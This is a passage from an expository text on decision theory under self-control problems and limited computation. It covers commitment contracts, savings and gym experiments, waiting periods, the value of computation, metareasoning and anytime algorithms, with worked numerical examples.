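$$\tfrac12\,[\,0.8\cdot 4-0.2\cdot 2\,]=1.4.$$

| Device | Ordinary day | Emergency | Value today |
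|---|---|---|---|
| None | Skips | Skips | 0 |
| Fine of 0.8 | Skips and pays | Skips and pays | −0.4 |
| Fine of 2 | Works | Skips and pays | 1.4 |
| Fine of 8 | Works | Skips and pays | 0.8 |
| No exit | Works | Works | 1.2 |
| No exit unless she proves an emergency | Works | Skips | 1.6 |

Under certainty, an agent who chose a large enough fine never paid it. Here she pays it one time in five even if she chose well, so breaking the contract doesn't show that signing it was a mistake.

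Every fine between 1 and 9 leads her to do the same things, so raising it within that range only makes emergencies more expensive. If the fine is between 4 and 9, she would be better off with no exit at all. A fine below 1 is worse than no fine, because it is too small to make her work and she pays it every time.

If the chance of an emergency is $p$, the device with no exit is worth $2-4p$ and the fine of 2 is worth $2-3p$. Both are worth less as $p$ rises, but the device with no exit loses value faster and becomes harmful once $p$ exceeds $1/2$.

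People may also know less when they sign a contract than when they have to carry it out. Bryan and colleagues raise this possibility about Rachel, the runner with the 1,000-dollar contract. Once she is running, she probably knows more about how much it hurts than she did beforehand, especially if people forget pain.

### Wanting both freedom and restraint

The economist David Kreps gave an early formal account of the wish to keep options open in 1979. As Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2003), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, describe his result, an agent with this wish can always be modelled as someone who is unsure what she will want and maximises expected utility. She values a menu $A$ at

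$$U(A)=E\Big[\max_{x\in A}u_s(x)\Big],$$

where $s$ is the taste she will turn out to have. Adding a dish can never lower this value, because she can always ignore it. (The quasi-option value of the wild valley came from the same freedom to choose later.) For Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, an extra dish could make a menu worse by tempting her.

Suppose their diner usually has the tastes she had before, but with probability 0.2 she arrives exhausted from a run, when the vegetarian dish is worth 4 to her and the hamburger 14. Without temptation, the mixed menu would be worth 10.8 and the vegetarian menu 8.8. If the self-control needed to refuse the hamburger on an ordinary day lowers her payoff by 3, the mixed menu is worth 8.4, so she prefers the vegetarian menu. If the chance of arriving exhausted rises to 0.25, she prefers the mixed menu, which is then worth 8.75 to the vegetarian menu's 8.5.

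Amador and colleagues ask what restriction would suit an agent with both concerns. She divides an amount $y$ between spending $c$ now and saving $k$ for later. Just before she chooses, she learns how urgent her present needs are, measured by a number $\theta$. Before learning $\theta$, she wants to maximise the average of $\theta U(c)+W(k)$, but when she chooses, she will maximise $\theta U(c)+\beta W(k)$. She can rule out any combinations of spending and saving in advance, but the restriction can't depend on $\theta$, because only she will know it. If she could prove her need to an outsider, a contract could set the right amount for each case, as in the last row of the table.

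Their solution uses the fact that, under the two formulas, her later self with a need of $\theta$ makes the same choice as her earlier self would with a need of $\theta/\beta$. Suppose needs never exceed 1.5 and $\beta$ is 0.8. If her later self has a need of 1.1, she will ask for the amount her earlier self would allow for a need of 1.375, which could be genuine. If she has a need of 1.4, she will ask for the amount her earlier self would allow for a need of 1.75, which is greater than any genuine need. The earlier self gains nothing by giving her later self more freedom in that upper range, so she should treat the most urgent cases alike. A *minimum-savings rule* does this by setting a floor on $k$ and leaving her free above it.

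The floor should apply to somewhat milder needs as well. If $\theta_p$ is the need at which it starts to bind, then in the ordinary case

$$\frac{\theta_p}{\beta}=E[\theta\mid\theta\ge\theta_p].$$

The right-hand side is the average need among the cases where the floor binds, and all of those cases get the split the earlier self would choose for that average. For example, suppose she has 100 to divide, her satisfaction is logarithmic in both periods, and needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5.

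| $\beta$ | Minimum saving | Share of cases in which it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | 0% |
| 0.9 | 42.3 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48.3 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 100% |

Even the best rule sometimes lets her save too little and sometimes makes her save too much. When $\beta$ is 0.8 and her need is 0.5, she saves 61.5, though her earlier self would have preferred 66.7. When her need is 1.5, the floor makes her save 44.4, though her earlier self would have preferred 40. As temptation grows, the floor rises and binds more often, until at $\beta=0.5$ it leaves her no choice about how much to save.

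A minimum-savings rule is optimal only if the distribution of needs satisfies a further condition. If $f$ is its density, then at every need below $\theta_p$,

$$\frac{\theta f'(\theta)}{f(\theta)}\ \ge\ -\frac{2-\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

For $\beta=0.8$ the right-hand side is −6, so the density may not fall by more than about 6% for each 1% rise in need. An even spread of needs easily meets this condition. The condition fails if most needs cluster at one level and slightly greater needs are rare. She could then do better by also ruling out a range of intermediate amounts. People who would have chosen an amount in that range would have to move to one end of it, and more would move towards saving than towards spending. When temptation is mild, the condition holds for nearly any distribution of needs.

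An agent could set up such a rule herself, without a law or a penalty, by putting the minimum into an asset that pays the normal return but can't be sold in time, like the one Laibson studied in *Golden Eggs*. Amador and colleagues also show that a minimum is still part of the best rule when the agent can resist temptation with effort, as Gul and Pesendorfer's diner does.

### Savers, smokers and gym members

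In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to test demand for a locked savings account. They surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients and offered the account to 710 chosen at random. The rest got either a visit encouraging them to save in an ordinary account or no visit. A client who opened the locked account couldn't withdraw money until she reached a date or savings amount she had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away, but it asked for documents such as a hospital bill. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

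Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to accept. After twelve months, average savings among all clients offered the account had risen by 411 pesos (about 8 US dollars) relative to the control group, equal to 81% of their earlier savings. This average includes people who turned the account down, so it measures the effect of offering the account.

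The lock prevented withdrawals but required no further deposits. John (2018) points out in *When Commitment Fails* that half of those who opened an account never paid in again, and that only six of the 62 clients who had chosen a target amount reached it within a year. Clients with a target amount could not withdraw their money until they reached it.

John's own experiment, with 913 people on low incomes in the same region, included an account that did require deposits. Everyone received a personal savings plan and an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. A random half could also commit to fixed deposits every week or every two weeks. They chose their own penalty for default, which went to charity. A quarter could take a withdrawal lock like the one in the earlier study, and the rest were the control group.

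| | Instalments with a penalty | Withdrawal lock |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Average extra saving, everyone offered | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Did not follow through | 55% defaulted | 79% made no further deposit |

John notes that the better average result for instalments fits the theory of Amador and colleagues, since a fixed instalment is a minimum-savings rule. But most people who signed up for instalments defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

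Clients mostly either stopped straight after opening the account or completed the whole plan, and more than half of the defaults came immediately. If the clients who defaulted were unlucky, like the agent who pays her fine in an emergency, one would expect defaults at various points in the plan. John's preferred explanation is that people underestimated their bias and chose penalties too small to change their behaviour.

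The emergency example shows why such a mistake is easy to make. The agent wants the smallest fine that will still make her work, because she may have to pay it in an emergency. Suppose she expects to give the future a weight of 0.55 tomorrow, but will actually give it 0.5. She then expects any fine above 0.5 to be enough and might choose a fine of 0.8, in a contract she values at 1.52. In fact she will skip the task every time, and the contract is worth −0.4. A larger fine would have protected her against this error, but she would have had to pay more in emergencies.

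In John's data, people who seemed more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less. Many of the other experiments she surveyed had low follow-through. In one, smokers signed a contract to forfeit their savings if they failed a nicotine test, and only 34% of them passed. An exception was a study by Kaur and colleagues in which the stakes were large and people set themselves modest targets.

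John also lists a 2002 study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch that let people set binding deadlines for their own academic essays, and reports that 68% did. That is much higher than the take-up for most savings contracts, perhaps because an essay has to be finished soon anyway, so an early deadline gives up little freedom.

The number of people who accept a commitment contract may be a poor measure of how many want to be bound. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered contracts to 1,248 people in an experiment on gym attendance. Many signed up to go more often, and attendance rose. But about half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer visits. Present bias can't easily explain both choices, since someone who expects to skip the gym too often has no reason to commit to going less. The experiment also found little connection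 between signing and measures of time inconsistency, and giving people information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts.

Some people who signed probably didn't understand the contract or didn't want to refuse. The Philippine take-up rates are therefore weaker evidence that many people are aware of their self-control problems. This doesn't undermine the measured effects on savings, which come from random assignment. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering their contracts made consumers worse off on balance, and that a simple subsidy per visit would have achieved the same average change more efficiently.

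### Why few people pay to be bound

In most experiments, only a minority of people choose to restrict themselves, and they will rarely pay much to do so. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, adds that the market offers very few pure commitment devices except those that behavioural economists or their students helped create. He argues that we should expect roughly this even of people who know they have present bias.

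In his model, an agent has to do a task once and loses an amount $L$ for every day she leaves it undone. Each day she learns what the task would cost her that day, which depends on how busy she is. The cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $m-h$ and $m+h$, and no contract can depend on it. Before the first day, she can bind herself to a deadline. The only deadline worth considering turns out to be the first day, and she wants it if

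$$\frac{h-(1-\beta)m}{2-\beta}\ <\ L\ <\ \frac{h+(1-\beta)m}{\beta}.$$

If $L$ is below this range, she would rather be free to wait for a convenient day. If it is above the range, she will do the task on the first day anyway.

Laibson sets $\beta$ at 0.7 and the average cost at 20 dollars, for an hour's work. In his main example, the cost varies between 0 and 40 dollars and each day of delay costs 5. The range then runs from 10.8 to 37.1 dollars, so she doesn't want a deadline. Working through the model shows why:

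| | Does the task when it costs less than | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline on the first day | Any cost | $20.00 |
| Free to choose, with present bias | $14.68 | $15.96 |
| Free to choose, without present bias | $20.00 | $15.00 |

Her bias makes her too choosy about which day to work, but this costs her only about a dollar on average, so even a perfect commitment device could save her no more than that. The deadline would cost her four dollars more than her procrastination does.

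At a daily loss of 5 dollars, she wants a deadline if the task always costs 20 dollars, but not if the cost can vary by more than 12.50 in either direction. Uncertainty can also make a deadline useful in this model. At a daily loss of 10 dollars and a fixed cost, she does the task at once without a deadline. If the cost can vary by more than 1 dollar, she is tempted to wait on some days, so a deadline helps. Once the cost can vary by more than 19 dollars, flexibility matters more.

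Demand for deadlines falls further when they cost money or when agents underestimate their own present bias. When Laibson adds a 5-dollar cost of finding and signing the contract, demand almost disappears. An agent who thinks her $\beta$ is 0.85 sees less reason for a deadline, so her range in the main example narrows to between 14.8 and 27.1 dollars, and a fully naive agent never wants one.

Laibson calls commitment "a hothouse flower" in settings like this one, but he accepts that other reasonable numbers would produce demand for it and that people may adopt free commitment devices. People are generally reluctant to pay for commitment, but an experiment by Frank Schilbach in India was an exception. It offered payments that depended on passing an alcohol test, and according to John's survey, 49% of participants chose these payments when doing so was free and 32% when it was costly. Laibson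 later suggested, in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), that even naive people may get commitment less visibly, by joining organisations that restrict them, because those organisations have a record of leaving their members better off.

### Making people wait

A compulsory waiting period is a much milder restriction than a deadline or a locked account. It rules out acting now, but every option is available again when the wait ends. A wait can benefit a buyer by showing her whether her desire will last, just as learning before choosing benefited the agent in the 60–40 gamble.

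Unlike that agent, a buyer may be sure that her passing wish will last. She then sees only the downside of waiting, so the pause has to come from a law or something she arranged earlier.

Present bias alone gives no reason to expect a waiting period to help. When the wait ends, the burden of acting is as immediate as it was before, so the agent should make the same choice. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, tested this prediction with 122 online workers, who counted the zeros in tables of digits at about a minute a table. A worker could do 40 tables in a first hour-long work period or leave some or all for a second. In most of the choices, putting tables off increased the total number to be done, to as many as 60.

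| Group | Learned the options | Chose | Started work | Tables in first work period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At the start | At the start | At once | 30.4 |
| Waiting period | At the start | After an hour | After an hour | 35.4 |
| Advance choice | At the start | At the start | After an hour | 31.6 |
| Late information | After an hour | After an hour | After an hour | 29.1 |

People in the waiting-period group put off less work than those who chose immediately, and so had less to do in total. The late-information group also spent an hour without work, but didn't know what their options would be, and they did no better than the immediate group. Getting used to waiting, or finishing an hour later, therefore can't explain the result. The advance-choice group, who decided about work that was still an hour away, put off significantly more work than the waiting-period group. Present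 bias therefore can't be the whole problem, because if it were, the advance-choice group should have been at least as patient.

The remaining difference is that the waiting-period group had an hour to think about the options. Imas and colleagues suggest that people form only a vague idea of how later work will feel, and that imagining it more fully makes them less short-sighted. The groups were small, but a laboratory version with 72 people gave a similar increase of 14%. The experimenters banned phones and conversation in the laboratory, so participants couldn't ask anyone for advice. Those who had waited scored no better on trick questions they hadn't seen in advance, so the wait seems to have improved their thinking about this choice without making them more careful in general.

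In a third study, Imas and colleagues gave coupons for flour to 258 customers of a grocery in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A coupon was worth one bag on the first day it was valid, and one more bag for each further day the customer kept it, up to five. When customers could use the coupon immediately, 25% took the single bag on the first day. When it became valid a day later, only 9% took the single bag on the first valid day. This result is harder to interpret than those of the other two studies, because customers with an immediate coupon were already in the shop, while the others had to come back whichever day they chose. Some customers may also have doubted that the shop would honour a coupon later.

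Dai and Fishbach's *When waiting to choose increases patience* (2013) found that people made more patient choices if they heard about a decision a month ahead. Imas and colleagues object that a month gives people time to learn new facts as well as to think.

We can't learn much about anger or despair from these experiments, because counting zeros is unlikely to provoke either. Psychologists distinguish a "hot", impulsive way of deciding from a "cool", contemplative one, and *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) relates this research to mandatory waiting periods.

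Laws that delay handgun purchases, typically by two to seven days, are a closer test of whether waiting lets people cool down. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared changes in deaths in American states that adopted such laws with changes in other states between 1970 and 2014, and estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Killings by other means did not change significantly, so people who had to wait for a gun don't seem to have turned to other weapons.

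States that choose to adopt a waiting period may differ from the rest in other ways, so Luca and colleagues also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. The estimate was again 17%. The Act also required background checks, which they controlled for, but they acknowledge that no analysis can account for every change in policing or drug use. The evidence on suicide is weaker. Most of their estimates show a reduction of 6 to 11%, but the result doesn't hold when they allow each state its own trend, and some estimates suggest that people partly switched to other methods.

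Luca and colleagues offer three explanations for the fall in homicides. The buyer's anger may pass before the gun arrives, the opportunity to use the gun may pass even if the buyer is still angry, or someone with a temporary motive may not bother to start the purchase. Only the first requires a change of mind during the wait, and we can't tell from death rates which explanation is right. Knowing would help in designing a pause. Imas and colleagues' workers benefited only when they knew their options from the beginning of the hour, but a pause that works by letting anger subside could help a buyer who spends it thinking about something else.

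## Stopping to think: the value of further computation

The workers who benefited from an hour's wait in Imas and colleagues' experiment received no new facts, only time to think. Even an agent who has every relevant fact can have reason to pause and think, as the chess player did.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, give the example of an agent who sees a whole number and is asked whether it is prime. She wins $1,000 if she is right, loses $1,000 if she is wrong, and gets $1 if she passes. She could in principle work out any fact about the number that someone might tell her, but she may still be unsure whether it is prime.

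Suppose someone picks the number at random from those below $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion). About 3.75% of these numbers are prime. If the agent knows that, she can say "not prime" without doing any arithmetic and expect to gain 0.9625 · 1,000 − 0.0375 · 1,000 = 925 dollars. If she works out the answer first, she gets 1,000. The calculation is therefore worth 75 dollars to her, and she should do it if it costs less. Halpern and colleagues expect many people to pass on all but the simplest numbers. But an agent who maximises expected money should pass only if she thinks the chance of a prime is within 0.05 percentage points of one half.

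### Counting the cost of thought

Standard decision theory has trouble explaining why an agent would stop to calculate. An exercise in the textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* describes an agent who can turn left, turn right, or sit down to compute the expected utility of each turn and then take the better one. If computing takes any time or effort, one of the two turns generally has a higher expected utility than computing first. So an agent who maximises expected utility should take the better turn without first working out which one it is.

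I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, distinguished two standards of rationality. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces the distinction to a paper he published in 1952. *Type I* rationality requires an agent's reasoning to agree with the axioms of decision theory, no matter what resources the reasoning uses. *Type II* rationality takes those resources into account. An agent who calls a prime number "not prime" fails the Type I standard, since the right answer followed from what she knew. But if the calculation would have cost her 100 dollars, she was right by the Type II standard not to do it.

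Halpern and colleagues formalise the second standard by having the agent choose an algorithm instead of an act. Let $s$ be the state of the world and $t$ the input, such as the number she has to classify. An algorithm $M$ has an output $O(M,s,t)$ and a complexity $C(M,s,t)$, which could be its running time or the memory it uses. She picks the $M$ that maximises

$$E\big[u\big(s,\,t,\,O(M,s,t),\,C(M,s,t)\big)\big].$$

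Suppose the number is 91. One very short algorithm prints "not prime" and halts, and since 91 is 7 × 13, no algorithm does better. An agent who was certain of every mathematical truth would choose it. To represent an agent who lacks this certainty, Halpern and colleagues allow mathematically impossible states of the world, such as one where 91 is prime or one where a program halts sooner than it really does. An agent who gives these states some probability can be unsure of the answer and of how long she would need to find it. The theory can therefore describe logical uncertainty, but it doesn't specify how much probability a sensible agent should give to a false statement of arithmetic.

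Accounting for the time and effort of computation also explains why people pay for some information that seems worthless under the usual definition. For example, a safe holds a secret number from 1 to 1,000, and learning it is worth a million dollars to an agent. The combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to sell her the first 20. Knowing them would still leave each possible secret number with a probability of one in a thousand, so a standard calculation gives the digits no value. But at one attempt per second, trying every combination would take about 35,000 years without the digits and about 12 days with them.

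### What one more computation is worth

Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, developed a formula for the value of a single step of thinking. Let $\hat U(a)$ be the agent's present estimate of the utility of act $a$, and $\hat U_k(a)$ her estimate after she has performed computation $k$. If she will act straight afterwards, the *value of computation* is

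$$\mathrm{VOC}(k)=E\Big[\max_a \hat U_k(a)\Big]-\max_a \hat U(a)-\text{cost}(k).$$

Suppose a player is choosing between move A, which she rates at 10, and move B, which she rates at 8. With more thought, she will revise B to either 14 or 2, with equal probability. If she revises B to 14 she will play it, and otherwise she will play A, so she can expect ½ · 14 + ½ · 10 = 12. Acting now gives her 10. Thinking further therefore gains her 2, and is worth doing only if she loses less than 2 by spending the time.

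Thinking about A can be worth just as much. If a computation would revise A to 16 or 4 and leave B at 8, she can again expect 12, because she would switch to B after the bad result. In general, if two options are $g$ apart and a computation will move one of them up or down by $h$ with equal probability, it gains her

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{h-g}{2}\right).$$

Further thought gains an agent nothing if it revises her estimates of the options too little to reverse their ranking. For a given size of revision, thinking is worth most when the options look equally good. But if it could separate them only slightly, it gains her very little, which is a reason not to agonise over two similar jobs.

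Horvitz and colleagues apply the same idea to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer program has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Untreated respiratory failure may lead to cardiac arrest, but needless ventilation may lead to a long hospital stay and pneumonia. The program will get no more observations, but computing the probability of respiratory failure from the ones it has could take a long time.

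The original example has no numbers, so suppose needless ventilation carries a loss of 20 and failing to treat respiratory failure a loss of 80. Doctors should then ventilate if the probability of failure is above 20%. A few seconds into its calculation, the program has narrowed the final result to either 5% or 45%, which are equally likely. Horvitz and colleagues say that if the program has to give advice at that point, it should use the average, 25%. It would then recommend ventilation, with an expected loss of 0.75 · 20 = 15.

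If the program finishes its calculation instead, a result of 5% means doctors don't ventilate, with an expected loss of 4, and a result of 45% means they do, with an expected loss of 11. The average is 7.5, which is also how much an instant answer would reduce the expected loss. Suppose each minute of delay adds 5 to the loss if the patient is in respiratory failure and doctors end up ventilating her. The probability of that is ½ · 0.45, so each minute adds about 1.1 to the expected loss. The program should therefore finish if it can do so in less than 6 minutes and 40 seconds. Finishing removes its logical uncertainty about the probability, but leaves the empirical uncertainty about whether the patient is in respiratory failure.

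### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

Russell and Wefald's formula treats each step of thinking as if it were the last, so it can badly undervalue a step that is useful only together with others. Suppose the agent with the prime number tests it by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on. If a division finds a factor, it confirms the answer she was going to give anyway, "not prime". If it doesn't, "not prime" is still the likelier answer for at least the first couple of hundred divisions. None of those divisions can change her answer by itself, so each has a one-step value of zero before subtracting its cost. If she values them one at a time, she will never start a calculation worth 75 dollars.

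The loss is easy to measure in a version of another example from Halpern and colleagues. An agent has a thick file on a yes-or-no question and initially thinks both answers are equally likely. Each page independently points to the right answer with probability 0.7. She gains 1 if she answers correctly and loses 0.02 for each page she reads.

| Rule | Pages read, on average | Chance of being right | Result after costs |
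|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Look one page ahead | 1 | 70% | 0.68 |
| Read until one answer leads by three pages | 6.4 | 93% | 0.80 |

After reading one page, she can see that the next will either add to its evidence or cancel it. Neither would give her a reason to switch. That would take at least two more pages, so she stops if she looks only one page ahead.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, therefore treat the whole course of thinking as a sequential decision problem. Each state is a record of the computations done so far and their results. In every state the agent can pay $c$ for another computation or stop and take the act that then looks best. If $N$ is the number of computations she does before stopping and $\mu_i$ is her estimate for act $i$ at that point, the value of a policy is

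$$E\Big[\max_i \mu_i - cN\Big].$$

They call the one-step rule *myopic* and prove that it never stops too late. If doing one more computation and then stopping is better than stopping now, the best policy must also continue, because it could do the same. *Learning to select computations* (2017) adds that the rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. In the paper's running example, where this condition fails, an emergency manager runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not make her confident enough to decide against evacuating a city, but two or more could.

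Hay and colleagues also show that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the file example, knowing the answer would be worth 0.5, so she should expect to read no more than 25 pages. But no fixed number of pages is certain to be enough, since the evidence may keep alternating between yes and no.

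Two people who read from the same file can end up disagreeing more than they did at the start, even if both follow the best stopping rule, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Suppose both stop when one answer leads by three pages, but the first reader starts with a leaning towards yes worth one page of evidence, and the second with an equal leaning towards no. The next six pages point to yes, yes, no, no, no, no. The first reader stops after two pages, 93% sure of yes. The second reads all six and stops 93% sure of no. If the first had read all six, she would have leaned towards no too. Each followed the best policy given the time reading takes, so their disagreement doesn't show that either was biased or careless.

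The agent also has to decide what to think about, and the answer can depend on an option that needs no thought. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case, and the agent knows exactly what the third is worth. She can find out the value of either uncertain option for 0.2. Working through the possibilities gives these net gains over choosing at once:

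| Value of the known option | Examine the first option first | Examine the second option first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Checking the second option is more useful when the known option is worth 1 than when it is worth 0, because the agent then has a good fallback if the second turns out to be bad. No rule that scores each option separately can get both cases right. Simulating an option also differs from trying it out, because simulating a disastrous move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A player may therefore benefit from thinking hard about a move that she would be foolish to test in a real game.

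Finding the best policy for thinking usually takes too much computation, so programs use approximations. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" rule that looks any number of steps ahead but considers computations about only one option at a time. In simulated choices between 25 options, it did much better than the myopic rule. They also changed a Go program so that it chose simulations by their estimated value, stopped when that value was too low, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, the modified program won up to 64% of its games against the original search method.

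The myopic rule can still be useful. Russell and Wefald call its assumption "untenable in general", but their Othello-playing program used it and soundly beat a standard search program. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, but theirs examined significantly fewer. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), most recent studies still rely on greedy or approximate methods, or keep to small problems.

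### Thinking about how long to think

*Metareasoning* is reasoning about what to think about and when to stop. It also takes time and effort, so an agent who wants to give a problem exactly the right amount of thought seems to need another calculation to work out how much metareasoning to do, then another for that calculation, and so on without end.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues run into this regress with agents that must plan while the world keeps changing, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They prove that finding the best schedule of thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself, but it still takes appreciably more computation. The agent may even have to solve the planning problem completely before it can work out how long to spend on it.

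The regress arises only if the agent has to optimise at every level. She can stop it by following a fixed rule at some level without evaluating the rule each time. Lin and colleagues do this with the myopic assumption. At every step, their program estimates whether one more round of planning would improve its plan enough to outweigh the delay, and acts if not. Stopping too early is less harmful to a rover than to the agent with the file, because the rover can think again after its next move, but she gives only one answer.

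An agent can also learn a rule from experience. The method in *Learning to select computations* relies on the fact that the benefit of further thinking usually lies between the benefit of one more step and the benefit of knowing everything. It takes a weighted average of estimates like these, subtracts an expected penalty for thinking, and adjusts the weights on practice problems. When it had to divide its simulations among several options, it achieved 99.1% of the best possible score. It also improved results in a simulated tornado emergency, even after a penalty for the metareasoning itself. The tornado result is more relevant to the regress, because a rule that chooses computations perfectly is useless if applying it takes more resources than it saves.

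Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, offer a third reply, partial optimisation. The agent works out the best stopping time from a simple model, and the calculation takes a small, fixed amount of time, $t_{mm}$. In one of their models, the value of thinking for $t$ seconds is

$$1-e^{-kt}-c\,(t+t_{mm}),$$

where $k$ measures how fast the answer improves and $c$ is the cost of each second's delay. The best time to stop is when another second would improve the answer by only as much as it costs:

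$$t^*=\frac{\ln(k/c)}{k}.$$

If $c$ is as large as $k$, the agent should act at once. Horvitz and Breese set $k$ at 0.1 and find that the best time is 9.16 seconds when $c$ is 0.04 and 2.23 seconds when it is 0.08. Comparing these times with a fixed habit of thinking for five seconds shows when the extra calculation is worthwhile (the values leave out the cost of $t_{mm}$):

| Cost of a second's delay | Best time to think | Value at the best time | Value of always taking 5 seconds | The calculation pays if it takes less than |
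|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 9.16 s | 0.23 | 0.19 | 1.0 s |
| 0.08 | 2.23 s | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.35 s |

Horvitz and Breese allow 0.01 seconds for the calculation, so in both cases it is easily worth the time. In a harder setting, the habit could be better. *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (2013) reports that when the same approach was applied to probability calculations, the benefit of optimising depended on how delay reduced the value of a solution.

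None of these replies guarantees that the agent is thinking for exactly the right length of time. Horvitz and Breese's agent needs estimates of $k$ and $c$, and she could always spend longer improving them. But the objection shows only that an agent can't justify every level of her thinking before she acts. She can still have a stopping rule that works well, and can find out from past decisions whether it does.

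Researchers have applied the value of computation to language models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a 2024 training method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a chain of reasoning for making the correct answer more likely and subtracts a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). The trained models wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. A longer chain isn't always worth the extra computation, however. Oh and Gobet cite evidence that models which start with a poor approach lose nearly 20% in performance and seldom recover through later checking. They propose that a model should assess a problem before it starts to answer, but haven't tested this.

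### Whether people stop at the right point

Experimenters can't easily tell whether a person has thought for long enough, because they can't see how much of a burden a minute of thought is to her. Someone who answers quickly may be careless, or she may find thinking unpleasant and be stopping at the right time for her. A researcher who is free to assume any level of burden could make almost any stopping point look optimal.

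It is easier to test whether people persist when thinking is more likely to succeed. Oh and Gobet describe a model of memory by Callaway and colleagues (2024), in which a person trying to recall something keeps searching only while the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort. In this model, the feeling that one knows a name but can't quite produce it is useful because it indicates that further searching is likely to succeed. Without that feeling, it is better to give up. Oh and Gobet say that the model has empirical support, which is evidence that people adjust their effort in the right direction, though they could still search too long or too briefly overall.

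In the experiment with online workers, those who waited an hour before choosing chose more patiently than those who didn't wait, but this doesn't show that the others should have thought for longer. Putting work off could add only about 20 minutes of counting, so an hour of thought could save a worker no more than that. Unless she found counting at least three times as unpleasant as waiting, she was right not to spend the hour. Five minutes of thought might have been worthwhile, but we can't tell from this experiment because it compared only an hour's wait with no wait.

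## Deciding while time runs out

The agent with the file lost 0.02 for every page she read, but she could still make the decision when she finished. In many decisions, options can disappear while the agent is thinking. For example, while a buyer compares two flats, someone else may take the better one.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, give the example of MYCIN, an early computer program that advised on infectious diseases. If identifying an infection took 48 hours, MYCIN could not decide until then. A physician often has to decide sooner, from early signs of bacterial growth.

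### An answer that is always ready

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe *anytime algorithms*, which avoid this problem. An anytime algorithm has an answer to give whenever someone interrupts it, and the answer improves the longer the algorithm runs. A chess program works like this if it searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeps the best move found so far.

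Their main example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, so objects appear at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end. Suppose the robot's only procedure takes four seconds and gives no answer until it finishes. The robot then fails whenever it has only three seconds to classify an object, and having ten seconds doesn't improve its answer.

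A *performance profile* is a curve showing how good a procedure's answer will be after each amount of time. Dean and Boddy use these profiles to divide the robot's time between objects. If returns diminish, the robot should always work on the object for which the next moment of analysis would add the most value. Suppose two objects will reach the end of the belt in 2 seconds, and $t$ seconds of analysis secures a fraction $1-e^{-t}$ of an object's value. If one object is worth 3 and the other 1, the best split is 1.55 seconds on the first and 0.45 on the second, for a total of 2.73. Spending all the time on the more valuable object gives 2.59, and dividing it equally gives 2.53.

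### When the option may disappear

Suppose an agent has one option, which is worth 1 if she uses it perfectly. After thinking for a time $t$, she can get a fraction $1-e^{-t}$ of that value, but the option still exists only with probability $e^{-kt}$. She gets no warning before it disappears. Her expected result is

$$V(t)=(1-e^{-t})\,e^{-kt}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1+k)e^{-t}=k$, so the best time to act is

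$$t^*=\ln\frac{1+k}{k}.$$

| Rate of disappearance, $k$ | Best time to act | Quality of the answer | Chance the option is still there | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

At $k=2$ she should act on an answer that is a third as good as it could be. If she insisted on a quality of 0.95, she would have to think for 3 units of time. Her expected result would then be 0.21 at $k=0.5$, and at $k=2$ the option would still be available only about one time in 400.

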